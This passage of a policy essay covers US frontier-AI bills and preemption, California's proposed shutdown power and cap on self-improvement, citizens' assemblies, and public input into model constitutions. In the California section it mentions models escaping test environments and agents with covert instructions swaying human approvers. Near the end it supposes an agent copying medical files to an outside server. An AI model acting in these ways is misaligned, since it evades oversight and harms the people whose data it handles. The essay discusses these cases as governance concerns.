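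Three other members, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Utah Republican Celeste Maloy, released a competing outline on 19 November 2026. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) announced the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act. The bill would require safety frameworks, incident reports, greater transparency and outside checks, with civil penalties and a targeted emergency power. Beyer said they were still seeking advice on its text.

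The table compares the laws already on the books with the FRONTIER Act.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act, systemic-risk models | FRONTIER Act, as introduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computation | Over 10^26 | Over 10^26 | Presumed over 10^25 | Over 10^26, correcting the misprint |
| Size test for main duties | Over $500 million revenue in a year | Over $500 million revenue in a year | None | Revenue and AI spending over 36 months |
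| Who sets the safety standard | The developer | Mostly the developer | The law, with guidance from a voluntary code | The Commerce Department |
| Who enforces | State attorney general | State attorney general | European Commission | Federal and participating state attorneys general |
| Maximum fine for ordinary violations | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of turnover or €15 million | $1 million a day |
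| Status | In force | Takes effect January 2027 | Enforceable since August 2026 | Bill |

For a large company, these differences can amount to hundreds of millions of dollars. Suppose Alder's developer has $10 billion in annual revenue and publishes a required document 30 days late. If a California court treated the delay as one violation, the maximum fine would be $1 million, which is less than an hour of the company's revenue. Under the FRONTIER Act, the maximum would be $30 million. A comparable failure under the European law could cost up to $300 million, although regulators rarely impose the maximum for a late document.

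### The dispute over preemption

The two proposals in Congress differ most over *preemption*, in which federal law displaces state law on the same matter. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Obernolte and Trahan have since tried more limited approaches. In June 2026 they released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Roll Call (2026) reported that it would have displaced state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but not laws on the use of AI. Trahan's office said the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized".

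The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours of its release, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but thought its sweeping preemption would make the country worse off overall.

The FRONTIER Act would preempt state rules only on disclosure, outside auditing and incident reporting that concern catastrophic risk. States could still regulate how organisations use AI, protect children and set rules for their own purchases. However, the preemption in this version has no expiry date. *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, a response from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects to the remaining preemption and the lack of a whistleblower channel.

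It is also unclear whether the bill would override existing laws. It would stop states from adopting or enforcing any law that places "new substantive obligations" on developers in these areas. A court might decide that SB 53's obligations are not "new", since the law is already in force. But the sponsors appear to intend the bill to cover SB 53. Their summary lists it with the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 among the laws that the bill would override, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong.

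If the sponsors' reading is right, California might be unable to enforce its framework requirement for up to a year before a federal one replaces it. The FRONTIER Act's preemption has no delayed start date, but large developers would have up to a year to publish a federal framework. The bill could also narrow the ban on false statements. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk wherever a developer makes them, while the FRONTIER Act covers only knowingly false or misleading statements in the report on a new model. Congress could solve both problems by keeping each state duty in force until an equivalent federal one begins.

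The sponsors favor preemption because they want one set of national standards instead of a patchwork of state rules, Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* reports. There is also a democratic argument for it. A company usually builds one version of a model for the whole country, so California's rules can affect people in Ohio, who can't vote for California's legislature.

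The patchwork is not yet very burdensome, though. California and New York use nearly the same thresholds, and the FRONTIER Act takes most of its definition of catastrophic risk from SB 53. States can also avoid duplication without giving up their own laws. For example, SB 53 already lets California accept compliance with federal incident-reporting rules in place of its own, if the federal rules are about as strict or stricter.

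Jacobs, Beyer and Maloy would have federal law set minimum requirements and let states add stronger protections. Voters could then turn to their states if Congress or the Commerce Department did little. Companies could also face stricter and more varied rules over time, particularly if California adopts its latest proposals. California does not give its own cities and counties the same freedom, because SB 53 overrides local rules from 2025 or later on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

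### California's plan for stronger rules

On 18 November 2026 California Governor Newsom released *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, a report by the state's Government Operations Agency. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarises its recommendations. Newsom had asked for the report in a September executive order. He cited dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped from testing environments and exploited weaknesses in outside systems.

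The report proposes that the state set baseline safety standards for all AI companies, rather than rely, as SB 53 does, on standards that each company writes for itself. Companies would undergo independent testing and verification during training, development and deployment. They would report more incidents and prepare verified ways to shut down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.

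It also recommends giving the state the power to cap *recursive self-improvement*, the use of AI to build more capable AI, which then helps to build its own successor. The concern is that models could improve faster than people can test them. A cap would let the state limit how far a company goes before outsiders have checked the results. It would apply to the internal decisions that SB 53 only requires companies to assess and summarise.

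Legislators would first have to decide what to cap. They could limit the share of research that AI agents do, the computing power agents can use without approval, or the number of new models a company can train in this way. Newsom's office describes recursive self-improvement as a scenario in which a model can design its successor "without human input". A company could avoid a law that used this definition by having an employee approve each step. This approval may be a weak safeguard, since agents with covert instructions can sway the people who give it. A workable cap would probably need to specify what the reviewer must check and how long the review should take.

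Developers could also move the work to another state or country. California has some influence over companies that want to sell to its residents, but a laboratory that uses its models only internally may not need that market. This is a good reason to prefer a national or international limit, but a state limit could still have some effect because moving researchers and computing facilities is expensive.

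The FRONTIER Act might leave room for such a cap, because it reserves only disclosure, auditing and incident reporting for federal law, not limits on self-improvement. As written, the bill could override California's mildest rules but leave one of the state's strongest proposals in place. Companies would probably argue in court that a state cap still conflicts with the federal scheme, and the bill's text doesn't settle that question.

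Newsom's AI safety recommendations are not yet law. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January 2027, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

### How legislatures can gain expertise

A legislator who votes on such a cap needs to know what AI research involves and how a company could avoid the rule. Congress once had its own Office of Technology Assessment for questions like this, but stopped funding it in 1995. A 2024 Supreme Court decision has since made it more important for the law itself to reflect this expertise. Courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute, so Congress has more reason to write precise rules or state clearly what an agency may decide.

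One option is a select committee, a temporary committee that a chamber creates to study a particular subject. House Democrats, who take control in January, could set one up without the agreement of the Senate or the president. It could hold hearings, hire specialist staff and, if the House gave it the power, compel witnesses to testify. However, select committees often cannot send bills to the floor. The House Energy and Commerce Committee, on which both Obernolte and Trahan sit, would probably keep that role for frontier AI.

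An expert commission can study a problem for longer and with less concern for the next election. California has had some success with this approach. After Newsom vetoed the tougher bill in 2024, a group of academics and policy experts wrote *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the California Legislature cited in SB 53 a few months later. Four outside advisers helped with the November 2026 report, among them Gillian Hadfield, who studies AI alignment and regulation at Johns Hopkins University, and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office. Such a group can only advise legislators, and its conclusions depend partly on whom the governor or legislature appoints.

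A specialist agency offers permanent staff who can update technical rules without waiting for a new law. The EU has the AI Office, which can also draw on a panel of independent scientists. The FRONTIER Act would give this job to a new Under Secretary, but *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the post is created by a single line in the bill's definitions. The Secretary of Commerce would choose the Under Secretary, and the bill does not require Senate confirmation. Within six months, the new office would have to write the rules for frameworks and for licensing outside verifiers, and decide what counts as a substantial change to a model. The bill's registration fee would cover only the cost of registration.

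An agency with too few experts may depend on the companies for technical advice, and one that recruits from those companies may share their assumptions. To address this, the proposed California initiative would require waiting periods before and after service on its commission. Those rules would also make recruitment harder, because many of the people who understand frontier models best work for the developers. Congress could instead allow an agency to hire these people, but require staff to sell their shares in AI companies and stay out of decisions about former employers.

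### Do these laws help large companies?

Under SB 53, a company that trains no model with more than 10^26 operations has no duties as a frontier developer, and one that does but has less than $500 million in revenue has only a few. The computing power needed to train such a model is already a much greater barrier than the cost of a short public report. The law therefore gives only modest support to critics' common argument that AI regulation protects large companies from competition because they can afford lawyers and auditors that a start-up cannot.

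The cost would be more noticeable under the FRONTIER Act. Suppose that frameworks, audits and legal advice cost a large developer $5 million a year. That is nearly 30% of annual revenue for a company at the bottom of that category, which earns about $17 million. But to be in the category, the company must also have spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years, so $5 million is at most about 1.5% of its average annual AI spending. An expense of that size would be unwelcome, but it would seldom decide whether the company could compete.

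Some details of the laws favour large companies. A flat fine of $1 million is 0.2% of revenue for a developer that earns $500 million and 0.01% for one that earns $10 billion. The European fine rises with turnover, which avoids this disparity for all but small companies. Frameworks under SB 53 must describe how a developer takes account of "industry-consensus best practices", and the largest companies have the most influence over that consensus. If licensed verifiers were scarce, established developers might book most of their time. The FRONTIER Act would require Congress's audit office to report every year on whether there were enough verifiers and whether they were independent of the industry, which could reveal a shortage without fixing it.

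### Does disclosure change anything?

Other critics think these laws require too little. The California Legislature found when it passed SB 53 that the major developers had already adopted and published safety frameworks voluntarily. For these companies, the law mainly made an existing practice mandatory. A developer can still release a model it has disclosed to be dangerous, as long as it follows its own framework.

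Published reports may also be hard to use. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, reviewed a federal framework proposed by OpenAI and found that the framework's severe-risk evaluations, comparable transparency reports and outside audits would rely on methods that do not yet exist. If two developers use different tests to measure whether their models can help with biological weapons, a legislator cannot tell from their reports which model is safer. A common test might make the results comparable.

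Disclosure still gives outsiders something to enforce. Before SB 53, a developer could quietly abandon a safety promise and face little more than criticism. Now the attorney general can sue a large developer that breaks its published framework, and employees who handle safety risks have some legal protection if they report it. Developers must also justify changes to their frameworks, which makes it easier for journalists and legislators to notice when a company weakens its commitments. These effects depend on the attorney general having enough staff to compare what a company promised with what it did.

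California's experience supports the view that disclosure is not enough. Less than a year after SB 53 took effect, the governor who signed it endorsed standards set by the state, mandatory outside testing and a power to shut models down. The recent incidents strengthened the case for this change, but they do not show that SB 53 failed, because the law never gave the state power to prevent them. From January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature a yearly report containing only anonymised totals of the most serious incidents it has reviewed. Legislators will be able to see whether these incidents are becoming more common but may not know which companies were responsible.

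## Panels of citizens chosen by lottery

A *citizens' assembly* gives a small group time to reach a more considered view than polls and ballot measures, which collect opinions from people who may have given AI very little thought. Organisers select the members by lottery so that they resemble the population. The members hear evidence, discuss it and make recommendations. Selection by lottery, or *sortition*, goes back to ancient Athens, and governments have revived it in recent decades. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, counted 733 such processes between 1986 and October 2023, according to the *Assembling an Assembly Guide* from DemocracyNext, an institute that promotes them.

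A *deliberative poll* is a related method that James Fishkin, now at Stanford University, developed in the late 1980s. Participants answer a questionnaire, learn about the subject and discuss it in small groups, then answer the questionnaire again. They don't have to agree or draft anything. The result is a set of figures showing how opinions changed, rather than the proposals that an assembly produces.

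### Commissioning and framing

An assembly begins when somebody with money or authority decides to hold one. Belgium convened 60 citizens to discuss AI in early 2024, when it held the rotating presidency of the Council of the EU. Its foreign ministry, FPS Foreign Affairs, organised the panel and chose the subject.

Whoever commissions a panel also decides when it meets, and the timing can matter more than what its members say. EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act on 9 December 2023, eleven weeks before the Belgian panel first met, so its members could comment on the law but had almost no chance of changing it.

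The organisers then write the question. The Belgian panel had to give its view on the further development of AI in Europe, identify risks and opportunities, and say what European politicians and companies should focus on over the next five years. Petit and Oleart (2026), two researchers who attended every session, object in *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy* that these questions took the development of AI for granted. Members who thought nobody should build certain systems had little opportunity to argue for that.

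The same thing could happen at the benefits office considering Alder. If the office asks a panel what safeguards Alder needs, the panel will probably approve it with conditions, but the panel can say no if asked whether the office should use Alder at all.

The Belgian organisers also asked for a "vision" instead of recommendations, because they expected technical advice to go out of date quickly. That worry was reasonable, but asking for a vision made the results hard to enforce. For example, one of the panel's nine messages was that AI should help people without replacing them, and neither ministers nor critics could easily prove whether the government had followed it.

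### The lottery

In sortition, organisers usually invite a large random sample of people, then draw the panel from those who volunteer. For a panel on AI, organisers sent 16,200 invitations and received 1,170 replies (7.2%), according to the Belgian Presidency of the Council of the European Union's *A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU* (2024). They filled the 60 places to balance language, region, age, sex, socioeconomic situation, origin and eligibility to vote in European elections.

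They did not simply draw 60 names because a small random group can easily miss a minority. Suppose 2% of people have a disability that Alder often misjudges. Each random draw has a 98% chance of picking somebody without it, so for a panel of 50:

chance of including nobody with the disability = 0.98^50 ≈ 36%

There is a further 37% chance of including exactly one such person. A random panel would need about 149 members to bring the chance of including none below 5%.

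Balanced selection solves this problem if the organisers know who has the disability, because they can reserve a place or two. But one person still can't speak for everyone with that disability, and the other 49 can outvote them. Organisers also choose the targets. Belgium aimed to give 34% of places to people aged 16 to 24, more than twice their share of the population.

Some people are less likely to volunteer, which is a harder problem. If people with the disability volunteer half as often as others, they make up only about 1% of the volunteers, and a simple draw of 50 would include none of them 60% of the time. Reserving places for them would restore their numbers, but those who volunteered might still differ from those who did not.

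An assembly in French-speaking Switzerland measured this effect. For its *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), the EPFL AI Center, a research centre at the technical university in Lausanne, sent a survey to 7,000 random addresses asking who would be free for four days in November 2025.

| | 734 who answered the survey | 177 willing and available | 40 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| University-level education | 44.0% | 49.2% | 37.5% |
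| Right-leaning (8 to 10 on a scale from 0 to 10) | 11.2% | 6.8% | 8.1% |

Volunteers were more educated and less right-leaning than the other respondents. The weighted lottery overcorrected for the surplus of graduates but only partly corrected the shortage of right-leaning members. A panel of 40 would still have about one right-leaning member too few.

The bigger gap is probably in civic engagement, which the table can't show. Only a tenth of those invited answered the survey, and the final members voted regularly and were unusually active as citizens. Organisers can make it easier to attend. Belgium paid each member €320 and arranged childcare, and all 60 turned up for the first session. But people who don't want to spend several days talking about AI will still decline.

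### Evidence, discussion and votes

Organisers may influence a panel most through their choice of speakers, because members who are new to a subject have little else to go on. More than 40 experts took part in the Belgian panel, most of them from research, consulting and business. Petit and Oleart noticed that trade unions and digital rights groups were missing. They also report that the organisers were concerned about how critical members were of AI in the early sessions, so they changed the speakers for the last session to "re-balance" the discussion.

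The Swiss case is less clear. The EPFL AI Center helped to pay for the assembly, and one of its professors gave the introductory talk. One of the 20 final proposals asks for lasting public funding for AI research and names EPFL as one possible recipient. The members may well have wanted this anyway, since 57% of those who answered the earlier survey trusted universities to develop AI responsibly. The members also gave the EPFL team 9.8 out of 11 for neutrality. However, they can't easily judge how speakers who weren't invited might have changed their views.

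An independent committee can reduce this risk by choosing the speakers or checking the briefing papers. Belgium had an oversight committee of outside experts, but it was responsible for promoting the panel as well as supervising it. It would have been better to give those jobs to different people.

Most of the discussion takes place in small groups, where a facilitator tries to stop confident speakers from dominating but can also steer the conversation. During a Belgian session on military AI, a member began to ask why speakers kept mentioning Ukraine but not Israel's use of AI in Gaza. A moderator interrupted and moved on to someone else, though the expert later addressed the point briefly. Stanford uses software to manage the queue of speakers and encourage quiet participants. The software treats every group alike, but people still write the agenda and the list of arguments it presents.

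Voting rules can change the outcome too. If 34 of 60 members want to ban Alder from benefits decisions, the ban passes by simple majority but fails under a two-thirds rule, which requires 40 votes. Organisers can avoid suspicion by fixing the threshold before they know what members think.

It also matters who drafts the text that members vote on. The Swiss members narrowed eight groups of issues to five and then split into five working groups, so about eight people drafted the proposals on each issue before all 40 debated them. In Belgium, members voted on each of the nine messages as a whole, and nearly all of them approved every one. The Belgian Presidency also published the objections. For example, one member opposed making polluters pay for AI's environmental costs because it is hard to say whether the polluter is the developer or the user.

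### What the two assemblies achieved

Petit and Oleart call the Belgian panel "citizenwashing", meaning that the organisers used the public to make existing policy look more legitimate. They found that the panel's conclusions largely matched the EU's plans to invest in AI and compete with other powers. But the panel also suggested that a tax on robots could pay for retraining, and warned that AI monopolies put too much power in a few hands, which would be unexpected if the exercise were designed to please technology companies. Petit and Oleart could follow only the French-speaking working groups, although they heard similar arguments from both language groups in the full sessions.

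On a scale from 1 to 5, the members' average trust in AI rose from 2.6 to 3.8, and their agreement that AI threatens employment fell from 2.9 to 1.5. The organisers surveyed only the panel, so the cause of these changes is hard to determine. Members may have learned that some of their fears were exaggerated, or the selection of speakers and the demonstrations of 15 AI applications may have won them over.

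Politicians and companies received the nine messages on 25 May 2024, according to *Artificial intelligence discussed with wit* (2024). In a statement on the Brussels Press Club website, the organisers acknowledged that EU policy did not adequately cover the panel's concerns about deepfakes and the environment. The foreign ministry had promised to pass on the members' work, but nobody had promised to act on it. Petit and Oleart conclude that the organisers never intended the results to serve a specific policy goal.

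The Swiss assembly made more concrete proposals. It called for a federal AI office, a tax on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses, a label for work made by humans, and an independent body to audit ethical compliance. But a university had convened the assembly, so the government did not have to respond. The EPFL AI Center describes the proposals as a basis for further academic and political work.

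### Deliberative polls run with AI companies

Meta, which owns Facebook and develops AI models, has held several deliberative polls with Stanford. In October 2023, 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States spent a weekend online discussing how chatbots should treat their users. Another 1,108 people answered two surveys but did not join the discussions, as Chang, Ciesla and colleagues report in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2024).

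This comparison group helps to separate the effect of the discussions from anything else that may have changed people's minds. One proposal would have let chatbots use past conversations to improve the user's experience without telling the user. Among Brazilian participants, average support fell from 5.08 to 4.02 on a scale from 0 to 10, a change of −1.06. In the comparison group it rose by about 0.09. The estimated effect of deliberation is the difference:

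−1.06 − 0.09 = −1.15

This was the largest effect in Brazil. Deliberation had a statistically significant effect on opinions about seven of roughly 36 proposals in Brazil, eight in Germany and eleven in Spain. Chance would produce about two in each country, so some of the changes are real, but most opinions changed little. Chang and colleagues reasonably treat the stable opinions as findings too, because participants kept them after hearing opposing arguments.

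The comparison has weaknesses. Only 39% of the people invited to deliberate finished, compared with 74% of the comparison group, so those who deliberated may have been keener. In Germany, the two groups already disagreed on 13 proposals before the weekend. The polling company YouGov recruited both groups from people who had signed up to answer surveys. Chang and colleagues weighted the results and consider them valid for each country's whole population, which seems too confident.

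In November 2025, 503 people in the United States and India took part in a similar poll on AI agents. Cohere, DoorDash, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and PayPal supported it. Participants were comfortable with agents doing low-risk tasks but wary of medical and financial ones, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*. They became more open to the riskier uses if the user had to approve an action before the agent completed it.

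It is unclear what the companies have done with these results. Meta published the findings of the 2023 forum in *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (Broxmeyer, 2024) and announced another forum in more countries. A Meta representative told Democracy Technologies that the company's commitment was real but that it was still working out how to bring such input into its system. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) reports what participants said but does not commit the company to specific changes.

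A company has less excuse for this than a government. Meta can change how its chatbot uses old conversations without asking a parliament to amend a law. It could at least publish a list of the proposals participants supported and say which it has adopted.

Neither poll asked whether a company should release a model. DemocracyNext's *Public deliberation can't be an afterthought in AI governance* summarises a speech in which Claudia Chwalisz, the institute's founder, argued that the consultations AI companies sponsor often leave out the most important questions. Companies have also used online opinion mapping and taken public input on the written principles for their models, and these methods raise similar problems.

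### The duty to respond

Governments usually consult the public by inviting written comments, which is much cheaper than an assembly. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) examined three such consultations on AI.

| | United States | Australia | Colombia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Open model weights | Safe and responsible AI | National AI roadmap |
| Time allowed | Five weeks in 2024 | Two months in 2023 | About a week in 2024 |
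| Submissions | 326 | 510 | 73 |
| Largest group | Individuals, 74% | Individuals, 36% of published submissions | Academics, 58% |

Aaronson and Moreno asked how each government contacted the public, what background material it provided, whether it tried to reach a broad range of people, who replied, and whether officials showed that they had used the replies. They placed each country on a scale of participation that begins with informing people and ends with letting them decide. All three governments informed the public, consulted it and acknowledged its comments, but Aaronson and Moreno found none of them responsive, which is the next step on the scale.

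Colombia published its final roadmap six days after comments closed. The ministry told the researchers that it had analysed the comments and included relevant ones, but the document kept the structure of the draft and didn't point out any changes. The American report mentioned the consultation without explaining how it had affected the conclusions. Australia did better, publishing a detailed response and setting up a temporary group of experts, as some commenters had asked. Aaronson and Moreno may have been too strict in giving Australia the same rating as the others.

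The study can't prove that officials ignored the public, since they may have read a comment and changed their minds without recording it. But people who wrote in had no way to know whether officials had considered their comments. The small size of Belgium's panel is less of a problem than it seems. The American consultation heard from five times as many people, but those people had chosen to take part, and many already had a stake in the dispute over open models.

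A lottery improves the choice of who advises the government, but it doesn't make the government consider the panel's recommendations. A formal duty to respond can help. Before the panel meets, the authority would promise to answer each recommendation in writing by a fixed date. It could still reject any of them, but would have to give reasons. In Belgium's German-speaking region, which has a permanent council of citizens selected by lottery, the parliament must justify rejecting a recommendation.

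Some supporters would go further and make a panel's decisions binding. The political philosopher Cristina Lafont, whose work Petit and Oleart draw on, objects that everyone else would then have to defer blindly to a few people selected at random. Voters didn't choose those people and can't remove them.

Ireland avoided this problem by having its panels on same-sex marriage and abortion make recommendations, then letting the whole electorate decide the questions in referendums. The same approach could work for a lasting rule, such as one on whether a public agency may let AI reject a benefits claim. It would be far too slow for decisions on releasing individual models, which companies replace every few months.

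### Can ordinary people judge AI?

Sixty people who start studying AI in February can't be expected to know by April whether a model could help someone make a pathogen. Some evidence from the panels supports this worry. On the last weekend of a 2023 European Commission panel on virtual worlds, a member asked for a definition of the metaverse, even though the panel had held its previous session in a virtual world. One Belgian member abstained from a vote because he felt he had been able to contribute very little to the debate.

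The results of Meta's 2023 forum suggest that people can learn about AI in two days but still miss important facts. The share of American participants who knew that chatbots reproduce biases in their training data rose from 57% to 69%. But only about half of Brazilian participants agreed that chatbots may give incorrect answers, both before and after the weekend.

Most legislators, like most panel members, aren't experts on AI, but they rely on staff and witnesses and have years to learn. A panel has a few days, so it makes sense to give panels the tasks that depend least on technical knowledge.

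If the benefits office plans to adopt Alder, a panel could first decide how many wrongly delayed claims would be acceptable in exchange for faster decisions, and whether a person must read every file before the office refuses a claim. These are mostly questions about values, and there is time to discuss them.

If an agent running on Alder then copies medical files to an outside server, engineers have to find out why. The panel would be too slow to do this, and the details might help other attackers. Officials also have to decide within hours whether to shut Alder down. But the panel could have set rules for that decision in advance, such as who may order a shutdown and what help claimants must receive while it lasts. Afterwards, a panel could review whether the officials followed those rules and had good enough reasons for their decision.

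This division of work answers much of the objection, but values and facts are hard to separate completely. A panel might say that no company should release a model that gives "meaningful help" to someone making a biological weapon. Experts would then have to choose a test and a passing score, and their choice could determine whether Alder is released. Whether the panel considered a risk acceptable would also depend on how large the experts said it was. Letting members question experts who disagree with each other would help, as would bringing the panel back to check whether the test matches what its members meant.

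A panel reviewing past decisions would need to see evidence that companies and governments prefer to keep secret, so its members might have to accept confidentiality rules, as jurors sometimes do. Most assemblies also disband once they have delivered their recommendations, which would leave no panel to do the review.

A permanent body would solve the second problem. Each new group of members could begin by asking what officials had done with the previous group's advice. *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI*, from the University of Edinburgh, recommends a standing assembly for the United Kingdom. That proposal came from a one-day meeting of 99 people, many of them from government, finance and universities, rather than from a panel chosen by lottery. Brussels already has a recurring assembly on climate policy. In autumn 2026, about 65 residents were due to advise the regional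 government on responsible digital technology (Hannaert, 2026, *FARI participe à la quatrième Assemblée citoyenne pour le climat de Bruxelles*). *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) calls for a global assembly.

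## Public input into how AI models behave

A citizens' panel advises officials or managers, who decide what to do with the advice. Developers have also tried a more direct method, turning the public's judgments into instructions or training material for a model. Anthropic has a constitution for its Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has a similar document called the Model Spec. Company staff write and approve both, but each company has asked about a thousand people what such rules should contain.

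In Anthropic's method for gathering public input, people submit statements about how a model should behave and vote on each other's statements. Researchers group voters with similar views, choose which statements to keep, train a model on them and test it. OpenAI instead asked people to rank sample answers.

### How Polis scores agreement

Anthropic collected its statements with Polis, open-source software for large online consultations. Participants see short statements and choose "agree", "disagree" or "pass". *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) describes the votes as a grid with a row for each person and a column for each statement. Most of the grid is empty because few people vote on every statement, so Polis fills the gaps with estimates. It then places everyone on a two-dimensional map using principal component analysis, which finds the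 directions in which people's votes differ most. A clustering method divides the people on the map into groups that vote alike.

To find statements that all the groups support, Polis estimates how likely a member of each group is to agree:

estimated agreement = (agreements + 1) / (votes + 2)

It multiplies the groups' estimates together to get the "group-aware consensus", a score between 0 and 1. Adding 1 to the number of agreements and 2 to the number of votes prevents extreme estimates based on a handful of votes. If only one member of a group has voted, and agreed, the estimate is 2/3 instead of 100%.

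Suppose 1,000 people vote on two rules for Alder, and Polis finds one group of 900 and another of 100.

| | Group of 900 | Group of 100 | Total supporters | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule A | 810 agree: 811/902 = 0.90 | 10 agree: 11/102 = 0.11 | 820 | 0.10 |
| Rule B | 630 agree: 631/902 = 0.70 | 70 agree: 71/102 = 0.70 | 700 | 0.49 |

Rule B has 120 fewer supporters but scores about five times as high, because a rule can score low overall if most of the smaller group dislikes it.

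The score protects a minority only if its members form a group of their own. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 voters have a disability that Alder often misjudges, and 18 of them are in the larger group. If all 20 oppose a rule that everyone else supports, the rule still scores 0.95. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) raises the objection that this way of choosing principles is a kind of majority rule. The objection oversimplifies the formula, but it is right about minorities whose members are scattered across the groups.

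The groups are also less reliable than the map suggests. According to *It Takes Three to Converse* (2026), a study of 119 Polis conversations, the software considers only two to five groups, so it looks for a division even where people broadly agree. The study recalculated the number of groups in 112 conversations and got the same number as Polis in only 70. The number of groups affects how statements score. A statement with 80% support in every group scores 0.64 if there are two groups and 0.33 if there are five.

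*Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (2026) points out that filling in missing votes also raises a democratic objection, because it attributes views to people who never expressed them. The formula counts only votes that people cast, but the estimated votes help determine which group each person's votes count towards.

A statement that hardly matters can also get a high score. Nearly everyone might agree that Alder should be polite but be divided over a rule on when it may contact the police. *Probably Approximately Consensus* (2026) therefore proposes looking for agreement on the subjects important to the discussion.

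### Anthropic's experiment

In 2023 Anthropic worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that had been running public consultations on AI. The nonprofit liked that written principles steer a model directly (Collective Intelligence Project, *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI*). Their invitation to Americans read, "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" (Anthropic, *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process*, 2023).

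*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports that 1,002 adults took part. The sample resembled the US population in age, gender, income and geography, but the recruiting company's tools did not let the researchers balance it by race. The researchers also screened out people who had no familiarity with generative AI, because such people had produced poor data in a pilot. The screening made the exercise easier to run but excluded some people who know little about AI and might still be affected by it.

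The researchers supplied 21 statements as examples, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's constitution. Participants had to vote on 30 statements before adding their own. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. After the researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and statements they considered irrelevant, 275 remained.

Some of those removals involved important judgments. The researchers dropped "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model could not report anything. An agent with access to email now can, so a developer who dropped that statement today would be removing a real policy question.

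Polis found two groups, with 708 and 386 members, which add up to more than the 1,002 reported participants. The researchers kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's existing constitution. The lowest score they kept was 0.723, which a statement could reach only if at least 72% of each group was likely to agree with it. The participants didn't choose the number 95, which was convenient for comparing two models.

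Staff then merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". In *Constitutional AI*, the training method Anthropic used, a model compares pairs of answers against principles like this one, and training uses its choices to reward better answers.

About half the ideas in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public's version emphasised objectivity, impartiality and accessibility for people with disabilities more than Anthropic's did. More than half of the public's principles encouraged good behaviour, whereas Anthropic's focused more on discouraging bad behaviour.

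Huang and colleagues trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same.

| Test | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and reasoning | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Social bias | Lower in all nine categories | Higher in all nine categories |
| Reflecting Americans' political opinions | 2 to 3 points lower for every group | 2 to 3 points higher for every group |

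The bias test checks whether a model relies on stereotypes when a question gives it too little information. The improvement was comparatively large for disability, which fits the public's emphasis on accessibility. The political result is probably due to the public's model declining more often to give opinions. But it gave more information on factual controversies. For example, it explained the evidence when asked whether the moon landing was faked, while the other model refused to answer.

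Human raters found the two models about equally helpful. On harmlessness, Anthropic's constitution had a barely significant lead of 22 points on the Elo scale, which chess players also use. That is equivalent to winning about 53% of comparisons. (The paper's table labels this measure "harmfulness", which would reverse the result, but the accompanying text treats a higher score as better.)

These tests show that changing the constitution changed the model, but not that public involvement reduced its bias, since company staff might have got the same result by writing more positive principles. The tests also didn't measure whether the model followed its rules. *C3AI* (2025), a later paper on writing and testing constitutions, noted that nobody had yet investigated how closely a model trained this way follows a specific principle.

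The model trained on the full public constitution was for research. Anthropic added one of the public's principles, about being understanding of and accessible to people with disabilities, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models, released in March 2024. It has since replaced the Claude 3 constitution with a much longer one.

### OpenAI's rankings

OpenAI also began its work on public input with the Collective Intelligence Project. In June 2023 they ran a pilot to find out which AI risks most concerned the American public. The resulting list was meant to inform model tests and release criteria, according to the OpenAI Forum's *Shaping artificial intelligence through collective intelligence*. By February 2025 OpenAI was running pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed how models behaved.

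OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a larger exercise in which about 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 requests on subjects where reasonable people disagree. All could read English, and about a third lived in the United States. For each request, they ranked four possible answers, explained their ranking and rated criteria for a good answer. OpenAI had a model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, which the participants did not read, and compared the two sets of rankings.

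Participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. They disagreed most over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI had already trained the ranking model on human preference data, so some of the agreement may come from that training and not from the Spec's written rules. This makes the 80% figure weaker support for the Spec.

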